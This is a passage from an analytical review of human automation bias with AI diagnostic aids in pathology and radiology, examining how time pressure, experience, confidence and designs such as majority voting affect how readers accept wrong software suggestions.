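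The article doesn't report how many distant suggestions were accurate, so it's unclear how much of the difference this explains. The researchers could check by selecting cases using only the first estimate and the suggestion, both of which exist before the participant gives a final answer. They would keep every case in which both were wrong in the same direction, including those the participant then got right, and compare close and distant suggestions within that set. If close suggestions still had more weight, the case for false confirmation would be much stronger.

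### Reliance and confidence when the software agrees

The higher reliance score for close suggestions, 0.55 compared with 0.49, is weak evidence that readers relied on them more. Random variation in readers' estimates raises the score more when the suggestion is close, although Rosbach and colleagues describe the score as independent of the distance between the first estimate and the suggestion. Suppose readers start at 30%, ignore the software and later say either 25% or 35%, equally often. Their average reliance score is 0.38 if the suggestion was 40% but only 0.15 if it was 60%.

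The difference in confidence, 3.87 compared with 3.24, is larger and fits the idea that agreement reassures people who are wrong. But patches that look easy may produce both agreement and confidence, so participants could have been just as sure before they saw the software's number. They also rated their confidence in the first round, so the researchers could compare each participant's two ratings of the same patch. If agreement reassures people, confidence should rise more when the suggestion is close than when it is distant.

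Feeling more confident when a second opinion agrees can be reasonable, because two estimates that agree are more likely to be right than one alone, provided they don't fail for the same reasons. If a pathologist and a program both mistake large inflammatory cells for tumor cells, they will agree on a tumor cell percentage that is too high. The agreement then makes the pathologist more certain without making the estimate more reliable.

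## Testing the effect of time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen both automation bias and false confirmation. A hurried pathologist has less time to check a suggestion, and some earlier research had found that people short of time fall back on what they already believe. Participants in the tumor cell experiment therefore estimated half the patches in each round against a countdown. That half was chosen at random, so each patch should have appeared about equally often with and without the timer across the group.

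### A ten-second countdown and a blurred image

The researchers first estimated how quickly anyone could enter an answer. They used the keystroke-level model, which adds up typical times for mental preparation and for physical actions such as moving a mouse or pressing a key. The estimate was about seven seconds. Pilot participants found this too short, so the team raised the limit to ten seconds, the average time per patch of the fastest pilot participant.

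A bar at the top of the page shrank as time ran out and changed from mint to deep pink. After 7.5 of the ten seconds, a blur covered the tissue and, in the second round, the software's panel. Participants could still submit an estimate after the ten seconds were up, because the team wanted everyone to rate every patch. The articles don't report how long participants took or how many estimates came late.

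The blur limited the evidence as well as the time. Slow readers lost sight of the tissue before finishing, but they could easily remember the software's percentage, which takes only a moment to read. They might have relied on the software because they were rushed, or because its number was the only clear information left. The time limit was also the same with and without the software, even though checking it takes time, since readers have to switch on the colored dots and compare them with the cells.

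Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one group a countdown with no blur and another a blur with no time limit. Recording what people look at before they decide would also help. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) examines how time pressure and an automated aid affect the way people search X-ray images of luggage.

The timer made the task only slightly harder, raising the average error without the software by about 1.7 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues report this increase as significant (p = 0.045), but they used a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. In their analysis of all four conditions together, time pressure had no significant effect (p = 0.19).

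### As many overturned answers, but larger errors

Negative consultations, in which a wrong suggestion overturned a correct answer, made up 19 of 280 aided estimates (7%) both with and without the timer. But these numbers are too small to rule out an effect of the timer. Even if all the estimates were independent, the data would be compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with a rate of 7%.

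The misled rate can also differ between conditions even if the counts are equal, because the timer ran in the first round too. If it made first estimates less accurate, there were fewer correct answers to overturn. Suppose pathologists received wrong suggestions after 60 correct first answers without the timer and 50 with it. If they abandoned 19 correct answers in each condition, the misled rate would be 32% without the timer and 38% with it.

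The overturned answers were further from the truth when participants were under time pressure. The average error was 19.42 points without the timer (standard deviation 17.37) and 27.79 points with it (standard deviation 20.71). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. They did not test the difference between the two averages.

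A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the cases as independent, gives the difference a standard error of √(17.37²/19 + 20.71²/19), or about 6.2 points. The observed difference of 8.4 points is only 1.35 times the standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +21 points. Errors made under time pressure could therefore be much larger than those made without it, about the same size, or slightly smaller.

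The evidence is weaker still because the cases aren't independent. The negative consultations may come from only a few patches, and how wrong an answer can be depends on the patch. Suppose overturned answers are typically 40 points off on one patch and 10 on another. If six of the 19 untimed cases come from the first patch and 13 from the second, the average error is 19.5 points. If 11 of the 19 timed cases come from the first patch and eight from the second, the average is 27.4 points. The five extra cases from the first patch would produce nearly the whole observed difference, even though the timer made no answer worse.

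Rosbach and colleagues argue that the 8.4-point increase in error is larger than time pressure alone would cause, since the timer raised the average unaided error by only 1.7 points. But the difference between the two increases is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Their explanation is that hurried participants followed the wrong suggestions more closely. The 2024 article on automation bias reports average reliance scores of 0.58 without the timer and 0.65 with it in the negative consultations. The standard deviations were 0.32 and 0.25, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, larger than the 0.07 difference. The explanation is plausible, but these 38 cases barely support it.

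### More reliance on the software

There is better evidence that participants relied more on the software under time pressure, because that evidence uses nearly all the aided estimates. The table shows the three measures that Rosbach and colleagues compared. The standard errors are rough calculations from the published results.

| Measure | Without timer | With timer | Difference | Rough standard error |
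|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Weight of the suggestion | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| False-confirmation slope | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.06 |

Only the difference in the reliance score is statistically significant (p = 0.017, two-tailed). This test compares each participant's average with and without the timer, so stable differences between people don't affect the result. The two earlier articles report scores of 0.49 and 0.55 instead of 0.48 and 0.54. The 2026 article leaves out cases in which the first estimate, the suggestion and the final estimate were identical, apparently 11 of the 560. If the earlier articles scored these as complete reliance, that would explain their higher scores.

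To measure the weight of the suggestion, Rosbach and colleagues fitted one model to the timed estimates and another to the untimed ones. The weight was significant in both models, but this doesn't show that the two weights differ. The articles don't give standard errors for these models, so the 0.05 in the table assumes that they are similar to those for the models of high-quality and low-quality advice, which used about as many cases. A direct test would fit one model to all 560 estimates and include a term for how the suggestion's weight changes with the timer.

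Some of the increase may be due to random variation, which raises the reliance score even when readers ignore the suggestion. Hurried estimates probably vary more. For example, readers might first estimate 30% and ignore a suggestion of 50%. If their second estimates are equally often five points above or below the first, their average score is 0.21. If haste increases that difference to ten points, the average is 0.38.

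The weight of the suggestion has a similar problem, because it rises when the first estimates are less accurate, even if readers never see the suggestion. The average unaided error was 13% higher with the timer, which corresponds to about 27% more variance. If the software is as accurate as unhurried readers and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the weight of an unseen suggestion would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. If readers' own errors also have a correlation of 0.5 between the two rounds, it would rise from 0.25 to 0.28. So reduced accuracy alone might explain 0.03 to 0.06 of the observed increase of 0.07.

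Pathologists may also be right to rely more on the software when they are short of time. Someone who has barely seen the tissue judges it less accurately and should give more weight to a second opinion. Under the same assumptions, the best weight for an independent suggestion also rises from 0.50 to 0.56. To show that time pressure makes reliance excessive, researchers would have to find that hurried readers follow wrong suggestions more than their loss of accuracy justifies.

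### Does haste replace selective agreement?

Rosbach and colleagues predicted that time pressure would strengthen confirmation bias. They measured this with the false-confirmation slope, which relates the AI suggestion's distance from the pathologist's first estimate to its distance from the final one. The slope was 0.65 in 105 untimed cases and 0.56 in 111 timed ones. They interpreted the lower slope as weaker confirmation bias and rejected their prediction.

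Rosbach and colleagues propose that pathologists with enough time compare the software's suggestions with their own view and prefer those that agree. Under time pressure, pathologists would accept suggestions whether or not they agree, to reduce mental effort, and automation bias would then hide confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues also point to lower confidence under time pressure, which might make people more willing to follow advice. But average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 without the timer to 3.63 with it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

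The lower slope with the timer doesn't show that participants switched from one bias to the other. If they gave every suggestion the same weight, slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 would mean that they moved 35% of the way to the suggestion without the timer and 44% with it. The weight of the suggestion, measured on some of the same estimates, rose by about the same amount. The slope would therefore have fallen even if participants had never preferred agreeable suggestions.

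To test the proposal, researchers need to measure the weights people give to close and distant suggestions separately in each time condition. Suppose that, without a timer, close suggestions have a weight of 0.60 and distant ones 0.40. If haste makes people rely on suggestions generally instead of agreeing selectively, the timer should mainly raise the weight of distant suggestions, perhaps to 0.60. If haste makes people rely more on all suggestions, both weights might rise by the same amount, to 0.70 and 0.50. The slope would fall in both cases, but the gap between the weights of close and distant suggestions would disappear only in the first.

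The existing data are too limited to test the effect of time pressure. Splitting the 78 cases with a close suggestion and a shared error by timer condition would raise the standard error of the suggestion's weight from 0.17 to about 0.24 in each group, which is larger than the difference the researchers would be trying to detect. A new experiment could show each reader wrong suggestions at fixed distances from their first estimate, such as 10 or 30 points, and assign the timer at random. It would also need a control group that repeats the task under the same timer without suggestions.

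### Conflicting results outside pathology

Findings on how time pressure affects people's use of automated aids are mixed. As evidence that it increases dependence, Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Stephen Rice and colleagues. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), a related experiment by Rice, Keller and colleagues, varied both the time available and the reliability of the aid. Participants short of time depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

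Rosbach and colleagues cite *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020; journal issue 2022) for the opposite result, reduced reliance under time pressure. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with a highly reliable aid, an unreliable aid or no aid. They saw the aid's advice before inspecting the image in the first experiment, and after inspecting it but before their final decision in the second.

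Time pressure reduced the performance of people working without an aid. It reduced the performance of people with an aid only when the advice came before the inspection, not after it. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so they were not making full use of good advice. The abstract does not report a drop in reliance.

The two lines of research therefore conflict less directly than the citations make it seem, because one result concerns how much people depend on an aid and the other concerns how well they perform with it. Their findings still differ on whether time pressure can help. Rice and colleagues found that hurried people benefited from depending more on a reliable aid, while Rieger and Manzey found no benefit from time pressure in either experiment. Differences in the task and in when the advice appears may explain some of this.

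The tumor cell experiment resembles Rieger and Manzey's first experiment more than their second, because the software's percentage was on the screen while participants examined the tissue. The timer raised the average error by 0.5 points in the aided round and 1.7 points in the unaided round. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the software softened the effect of time pressure. But their test of whether the timer's effect depended on the software was far from significant (p = 0.46), so the experiment doesn't show that it did.

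Luggage screening also differs from estimating tumor cells because the screener makes a yes-or-no decision and so cannot move partway toward the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a closer comparison, a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with AI advice. People with less time were less able to move away from the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of price judgments in which time pressure did not significantly affect anchoring.

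### A deadline for the day's work

A ten-second timer on each image reproduces the shortage of time in pathologists' work, but not the other conditions. Pathologists normally have a number of cases to finish, and can spend longer on one by hurrying through others. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of pressures in a neighboring specialty, defines workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time, and adds that urgent cases interrupt other work.

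The deadline may apply to the final report rather than to reading slides. *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (2026) describes studies that test whether substances harm animals' tissues. Slide review often comes near the end of these studies, and the date of the final report rarely moves, so earlier delays leave the pathologist less time. Data handling and administrative work take up much of that time.

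In the tumor cell experiment, each timed patch had its own ten-second limit and a late answer carried no penalty, so accepting a suggestion quickly did not leave more time for the next patch, as it would under a shared deadline. The timed half of a round also lasted only a few minutes if participants kept to the limit, too short to cause the tiredness of a long working day. Real time pressure could therefore be more harmful than the countdown. But it could also be less harmful, because a pathologist who can choose where to spend time may slow down for a suspicious suggestion.

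Software can influence how long a reader spends on each image. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. Many of the tagged examinations were probably easier, so the tag didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. If the tag caused some of it, a cancer wrongly tagged as normal would get less attention than the same cancer without a tag. An experiment that sets the same time limit for every image largely prevents this shift in attention, so it can't measure the resulting errors.

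Hospital records could show whether radiologists agree with software more often when they are busy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, breaks down agreement by the time of day of the scan. But patients scanned at night may differ from those scanned during the day, and agreement alone doesn't show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Researchers would also need a reliable diagnosis for each scan and the number of cases waiting at the time.

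An experiment could avoid these problems by giving pathologists an hour to read either 20 or 40 slides and letting them divide the time as they like. The same 20 slides, including those with wrong suggestions, would appear in both sets, so that a heavier workload would not also mean harder cases. For comparison, each pathologist would need to read those slides without suggestions under the same workload.

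## Testing the effects of experience, confidence and trust

Studies of experience, confidence and trust mostly compare people who already differ, often in several ways at once, because researchers can't randomly assign years of experience the way they can randomly choose which images get a countdown.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

Trust is a pathologist's opinion of the software, confidence is how sure they are of their own answer, and reliance is how much they follow the software's suggestions. A pathologist may trust the software but reject its number on an easy patch, or distrust it but copy its number on a hard one. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people tended to follow automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. If that is right, trust alone doesn't predict whether a pathologist will follow a suggestion.

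Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. In the survey *Perception of Pathologists in Poland of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 68 pathologists rated their trust in AI results at a median of 7 out of 10, although more than half had never used such software. For *PathNarratives*, eight pathologists rated a program that classifies tissue, and their average score for trust and confidence in it rose from 3.88 to 4.63 when it showed more detail. Neither result shows whether these pathologists would accept a wrong suggestion.

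Some questionnaires don't clearly separate trust from reliance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, participants rated their trust in the system and their agreement with its suggestion for each image. If their agreement was above neutral, the researchers counted the AI's diagnosis as the participant's own. But a participant who would have said "benign" anyway can agree with a suggestion of "benign" without relying on it.

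To measure reliance, researchers need to compare answers with and without the suggestion. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 participants to find mitoses in brain tumor images, first alone and later with AI. The participants ranged from medical students to specialists. The study used two measures from earlier research. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that readers correct after seeing correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that readers keep despite wrong advice, so it is 100% minus the misled rate.

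In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) had 20 radiologists look for nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on seven chest scans each. The radiologists assessed each scan alone, then saw the AI's findings and could revise their answers. Half also saw the nodule features that supposedly explained the AI's conclusions. Trust fell significantly in that group, but the number of revised assessments did not differ significantly between the groups.

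The radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, but their confidence in those findings changed in 82, usually upward, so in at least 55 assessments their confidence changed while the number of nodules stayed the same. The finding on trust is less certain because Ewals and colleagues planned the experiment to detect a large difference in behavior, such as 30% of assessments revised in one group and 10% in the other. The experiment could have missed a smaller effect of trust.

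The table shows which of the three the main pathology studies measured.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Perception of Pathologists in Poland of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* | Survey answers, with no reading task | Trust |
| *PathNarratives* | Ratings of the software's output | Trust |
| Meyer and colleagues | Opinions of AI, and grades with and without advice | Trust and reliance |
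| Rosbach and colleagues | Confidence in each estimate, and movement relative to the suggestion | Confidence and reliance |
| Gu and colleagues | How often readers accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice | Reliance |
| Guo and colleagues | Correct diagnoses replaced by the model's wrong ones | Reliance |
| Kiani and colleagues | Accuracy with and without wrong predictions on the same slides | Reliance, indirectly |

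Rosbach and colleagues suggest that experienced pathologists may trust their own judgment more, and that the example cells on the screen may have increased trust in the software. Both ideas are plausible, but the tumor cell experiment didn't test them, and neither its methods nor its appendix describes a trust scale.

### Experience in the tumor cell experiment

Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model to 549 aided estimates to see whether experience and confidence predicted the reliance score, which runs from 0 for keeping the first estimate to 1 for adopting the suggestion. Participants had reported their years of experience in four bands, and had rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate in both rounds. The result can be written as:

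predicted reliance = 0.51 − 0.06 × E − 0.03 × (U − 1) + 0.08 × (A − 1)

E is the experience band, from 0 for under five years to 3 for over 15 years. U is confidence in the unaided estimate and A is confidence in the estimate made with AI. The 0.51 is therefore the predicted reliance score for someone with under five years of experience who was "not at all confident" both times. The average reliance score in the experiment is also 0.51, but only by coincidence.

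For a reader with under five years of experience who rates both confidences 4 out of 5, the prediction is 0.51 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.66. For an equally confident reader with over 15 years, the prediction is 0.18 lower, at 0.48. If both readers moved straight toward the suggestion, the first would cover about two-thirds of the distance and the second about half.

| Experience | Participants | Predicted reliance, both confidences 4 of 5 |
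|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 to 10 years | 8 | 0.60 |
| 10 to 15 years | 3 | 0.54 |
| Over 15 years | 15 | 0.48 |

Only two participants had under five years of experience, so the 0.66 is weak evidence about beginners. The model assumes that each step from one experience band to the next has the same effect, and it extrapolates to beginners mainly from the eight participants with 5 to 10 years and the 15 with more than 15. The predicted difference between those two groups is 0.12 (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.18).

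The evidence for the effect of experience is also somewhat weaker than the published p-value of less than 0.001 implies. Each person's experience is the same for every patch, so the test's degrees of freedom should depend on the number of people, 28, rather than the number of estimates. With about 25 degrees of freedom, the published t value of −3.30 gives a p-value of about 0.003, which is still significant.

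A more serious problem is that random variation in pathologists' estimates raises the reliance score even when they ignore the software. If experienced pathologists' estimates vary less between readings, they will appear to rely less on the suggestions even if they don't.

Years of experience may also be the wrong measure, because a pathologist who has practiced for 20 years may estimate tumor cell percentage far less often than a younger colleague. Gu and colleagues grouped their participants by training instead, and expected the specialists in nervous system diseases to be the most familiar with finding mitoses in brain tumors.

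### Does confidence cause reliance or result from it?

Confidence in the unaided estimate had only a small association with reliance. Each additional point of confidence lowered the predicted reliance score by 0.03 (p = 0.050, confidence interval −0.07 to 0.00). Rosbach and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that more confident pathologists depend less on the software, but the data are almost as compatible with no effect.

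Confidence with AI had a larger association, 0.08 per point, in the opposite direction. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that readers who feel reassured by the software may follow it more. But participants gave this rating when they submitted their estimate, after seeing the suggestion, so their confidence may have resulted from agreeing with the software.

Suppose two readers both estimate 40% alone and later see a software suggestion of 60%. One changes the estimate to 58%, sees that it nearly matches the software's, and rates confidence 5. The other changes it to 42%, sees the gap of 18 points, and rates confidence 3. Their reliance scores are 0.9 and 0.1. A model fitted to many such readers would link high confidence with high reliance, even though the readers chose their final estimates before forming the confidence they reported.

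This order is plausible. Smith and Marshall, whom Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that seeing an anchor makes people more confident in their final judgment. In the tumor cell experiment, average confidence rose from 3.30 without the software to 3.64 with it, though practice may also have contributed.

The two confidence ratings also need to be read together. A reader with over 15 years of experience whose confidence rises from 3 without AI to 5 with it has a predicted reliance of 0.59. If confidence falls from 5 to 3, the prediction is 0.37. A reader who is one point more confident in both rounds has a predicted reliance 0.05 higher. So the model mainly links reliance with a gain in confidence between the rounds, which agreement with the software would produce. It doesn't show that generally confident people rely less on AI.

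To find out whether confidence or the change in answer comes first, researchers could show the patch again in the second round and ask for a confidence rating before showing the software's number. If that rating predicted how much readers then changed their answers, confidence would be a more convincing cause. Researchers would also need to separate readers' general confidence from how easy the patch is, because either could make a reader sure of an answer.

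### Planted errors in mammography

Experiments in radiology have compared levels of experience more directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the next step in a patient's care. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America.

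| Experience | Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

All three groups did much worse on mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the profession, chose the wrong category for more than half of them.

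However, each difference in the last column combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice, because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading. The differences therefore don't show how much the wrong suggestions alone lowered accuracy. For example, if inexperienced readers would have been right 50% of the time without AI advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and correct advice raised it by the other 30.

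Without unaided readings, resistance to wrong advice is also hard to separate from skill. Suppose inexperienced readers would have been right about 35% of the wrongly labeled mammograms on their own, and very experienced readers about 80%. If wrong advice never corrected an error, both groups would have lost about 43% of their correct answers. The two groups would then have been equally easy to mislead, and the experienced group would have scored higher only because it started with more correct answers. The difference in skill would have to be very large to explain the whole result, so the experienced readers probably did resist more, but by an unknown amount.

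When the suggested category was too high, the average degree of bias toward it also fell with experience, from 4.0 among inexperienced readers to 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among very experienced ones. The inexperienced group differed significantly from both others. Readers who resist categories that are too high, which can lead to unnecessary tests, may not resist ones that are too low, which can delay a cancer diagnosis.

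The same difficulty with baselines arises in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with residents. Misleading AI nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. But even when the AI was right, the early-stage residents chose the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases. The researchers acknowledge that the problem may partly be a lack of skill unrelated to the AI. The result also suggests that a few months of relevant training can matter, an effect that would be hard to detect if experience were measured only by years in the profession.

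### False alarms in brain scans

In the experiment *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), three residents, three general radiologists and three neuroradiologists read the same 20 scans both with and without a commercial program, at least four weeks apart. The researchers selected scans on which the program had really raised false alarms, rather than planting them. Before the experiment, they showed the readers five correct detections to build trust.

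The researchers compared how the readers rated the same blood vessels with and without the false alarm. Each group made 30 ratings in each condition, from 1 ("certainly not present") to 4 ("certainly present").

| Readers | Rated "certainly not present" alone | Rated "certainly not present" with the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| General radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
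| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the residents' ratings changed significantly. Not every change was a wrong diagnosis, since a reader who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" still thought there was no aneurysm. But the false alarms also led the residents to ask for follow-up MRI scans more often, 21 times compared with nine without the alarms.

The residents also gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the program. For three residents and 12 aneurysms, this means about 11 more detections, compared with 12 more MRI recommendations for false alarms. The general radiologists and neuroradiologists found nearly all the aneurysms without the program, so it could add little.

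This balance would be worse in practice because aneurysms are much rarer than in the experiment, where half the scans contained a real aneurysm and the other half contained a false alarm. The researchers estimate that if 2% of patients had an aneurysm, only about one in nine of the program's findings would be real. A resident who followed up every alarm would then order many more unnecessary scans for each aneurysm found.

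Each group had three readers, so one unusual resident could account for much of the difference. The result still agrees with the mammography experiment, and differences in skill can't explain it as easily because the comparison is between the same readers on the same vessels.

Some experienced readers said that in practice they might follow up an alarm even if they thought an aneurysm was unlikely, to avoid legal trouble if they turned out to be wrong. They would then be relying on the software without trusting it. Researchers would not detect this with a questionnaire about the software, or with an experiment in which readers face no legal risk.

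### How experience can cause correct advice to be ignored

If experienced pathologists make more accurate estimates than beginners, they should give the software's suggestions less weight. Suppose the software's typical error is 10 percentage points, a beginner's is 15 and an expert's is 8, and all the errors are unrelated. The best weight for the suggestion is then about 0.69 for the beginner and 0.39 for the expert. That difference of 0.30 is larger than the 0.18 between the lowest and highest experience bands in the tumor cell model, so lower reliance among experts needn't mean that they undervalue the software.

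Experts may also be better at recognizing mistakes, such as an inflammatory cell marked as a tumor cell. This would let them reject wrong suggestions while still accepting correct ones. A general habit of sticking to their own answers would also protect them from wrong suggestions, but it would make them reject correct ones too.

The invented readers below each see 100 suggestions that contradict their first answer, and either the reader or the software is right each time. The beginner accepts 60% of both the correct and the wrong suggestions, and the stubborn expert accepts 20% of both. The discerning expert accepts 80% of the correct suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones.

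| Reader | Correct answers kept despite wrong advice | Final answers correct if the software is right 50 times | Final answers correct if the software is right 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 40% | 50 | 56 |
| Stubborn expert | 80% | 50 | 32 |
| Discerning expert | 80% | 80 | 80 |

An experiment that reports results only for wrong suggestions can't distinguish the two experts. The stubborn expert resists wrong suggestions twice as well as the beginner, but does no better than the beginner overall when the software is right half the time, and much worse when it is usually right.

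Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experience may lead pathologists to underuse accurate advice. Their model can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't separate correct from wrong suggestions. The radiology experiments don't settle the question either. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers did about as well as the others when the suggestions were correct, but they may have reached most of those answers without help. In the aneurysm experiment, the neuroradiologists had missed too few aneurysms to show whether they would accept a correction.

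Experience with earlier software could also make readers reject good advice. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, recorded whether participants had used detection software before. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older systems and might distrust AI as a result. Experience with software is separate from experience examining tissue, so a pathologist can have a lot of either without the other.

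Surveys don't show that older or more experienced pathologists generally have a lower opinion of AI. The review *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology* describes one study in which pathologists over 40 were more confident than younger ones that AI would reduce errors, and another that found no significant effect of age on attitudes. If experienced pathologists do rely less on suggestions, a low opinion of AI is not an obvious explanation.

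## Comparing designs meant to reduce uncritical acceptance

A good safeguard makes pathologists reject more of the software's wrong suggestions while still accepting the correct ones, without taking too much of their time. Hospitals that switched the software off would avoid its wrong suggestions but lose its help in correcting pathologists' mistakes.

Gu and colleagues tested one safeguard, majority voting, with pathologists and trainees. The studies described below, on answering before seeing the AI's suggestion, cognitive forcing and feedback, involved veterinary radiologists, lay volunteers and physicians from various specialties, so their results may not hold for pathologists.

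### Majority votes among pathologists

Voting helps when a wrong suggestion misleads only a minority of readers. Suppose it misleads each of three readers with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if the suggestion misleads at least two of them, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. If the same suggestions always mislead all three readers, the probability stays at 0.3.

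Readers who never talk to each other can still accept the same wrong suggestions, because some are more convincing than others. Suppose half the wrong suggestions mislead 5% of readers and the other half mislead 55%. A single reader would be misled 30% of the time on average. A majority vote of three readers would be wrong less than 1% of the time on the first half and 57% of the time on the second, or 29% overall, which is barely better than a single reader.

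Majority voting can even let more errors through. In the labeling experiment by Marzahl and colleagues, experts left 77% of the moderately convincing false mitosis marks in place. If three such experts had voted on each mark, the majority would have accepted about 87% of them.

The same arithmetic applies to tumor cell percentages if the group reports the median of its three estimates, because the median always falls on the side of 25% that most readers chose.

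The experiment by Gu and colleagues had 32 participants: 12 specialists, six general pathologists, ten residents and four medical students. They looked for 88 mitoses in 48 images without meeting or voting. The researchers drew random groups from the finished answers and kept every cell that more than half of a group had marked. They left out three participants who hardly used the AI, and based the two reliance measures on 25 of the remaining 29.

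| Measure | One reader with AI | Vote of three | Vote of nine | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers kept despite wrong advice | 73.5% | 96.4% | 96.7% | – |
| Wrong first answers corrected after correct advice | 77.9% | 85.2% | 87.8% | – |
| Reported mitoses that were real | 82.4% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| Real mitoses found | 81.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 84.1% |

Three readers voting did better than one on both reliance measures, so the vote reduced acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of correct advice. Most of the benefit came from the first two extra readers. When the AI wrongly marked a cell, more readers called it a mitosis than when they worked without AI, but usually still fewer than half, which helps explain why a majority vote worked.

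The results may differ from those of the labeling experiment because Marzahl's experts had to delete a false mark to reject it, whereas Gu's readers apparently had to click on a cell to report it and so could reject a suggestion by doing nothing.

The first row of the table probably exaggerates how well majority voting protects against wrong advice. A single reader lost 26.5% of correct answers to wrong advice. If three such readers voted on the same cells and their errors were independent, the vote would still lose about 17%, but the published figure is only 3.6%.

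A likely reason is that the two figures cover different cells. The figure for a single reader covers the cells that reader had classified correctly without AI, while the figure for a group covers those that most of its members had. A mitosis that one reader found by luck and missed the next time therefore counts against that reader, but not against a group in which the other two never found it. The drop from 26.5% to 3.6% reflects both better resistance to the AI and a reduction in ordinary inconsistency.

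The statistical tests also look more precise than they are. For each group size, the researchers drew 100 groups from the same small pool of readers, so the groups shared many members. Drawing 10,000 groups would have narrowed the confidence intervals further, even though the number of pathologists would have stayed the same.

Detection accuracy improved less than reliance did. Going by the percentages in the table, one reader found about 72 of the 88 mitoses and reported about 15 false ones. A vote of three found about 74 and reported about eight false ones, while the AI alone found 74 and reported three false ones. The drop in false mitoses was statistically significant for groups of five or more but not for groups of three, and no group size found significantly more real ones. About half the readers saw more than three wrong AI marks, because they had set the AI to its highest sensitivity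 for most images, which added less certain suggestions.

The main drawback of voting is the extra reading time. One reader with AI needed about 23 minutes for the 48 images, so three needed about 69 minutes in total, plus the time to organize the vote. Gu and colleagues suggest using three readers when both the AI and the pathologists are confident, and larger groups for harder cases.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

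Software can also hide its suggestion until the reader has given an answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the results and could revise their answers.

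The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71% of the marked findings, compared with 65% among those who answered before seeing them. The gap came from non-urgent findings, since the two groups reported almost the same share of findings that needed immediate care (67% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into urgent findings.

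Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% confidence cutoff helps isolate the triangle's effect. The two groups should be much alike, except that only findings above the cutoff got a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the cutoff in the researchers' statistical model. It also jumped by 11 points among those who answered first. They had made nearly all their decisions before any triangle appeared, so most of that jump must reflect real differences between the findings. The triangle's effect was therefore probably closer to 13 points than to 24.

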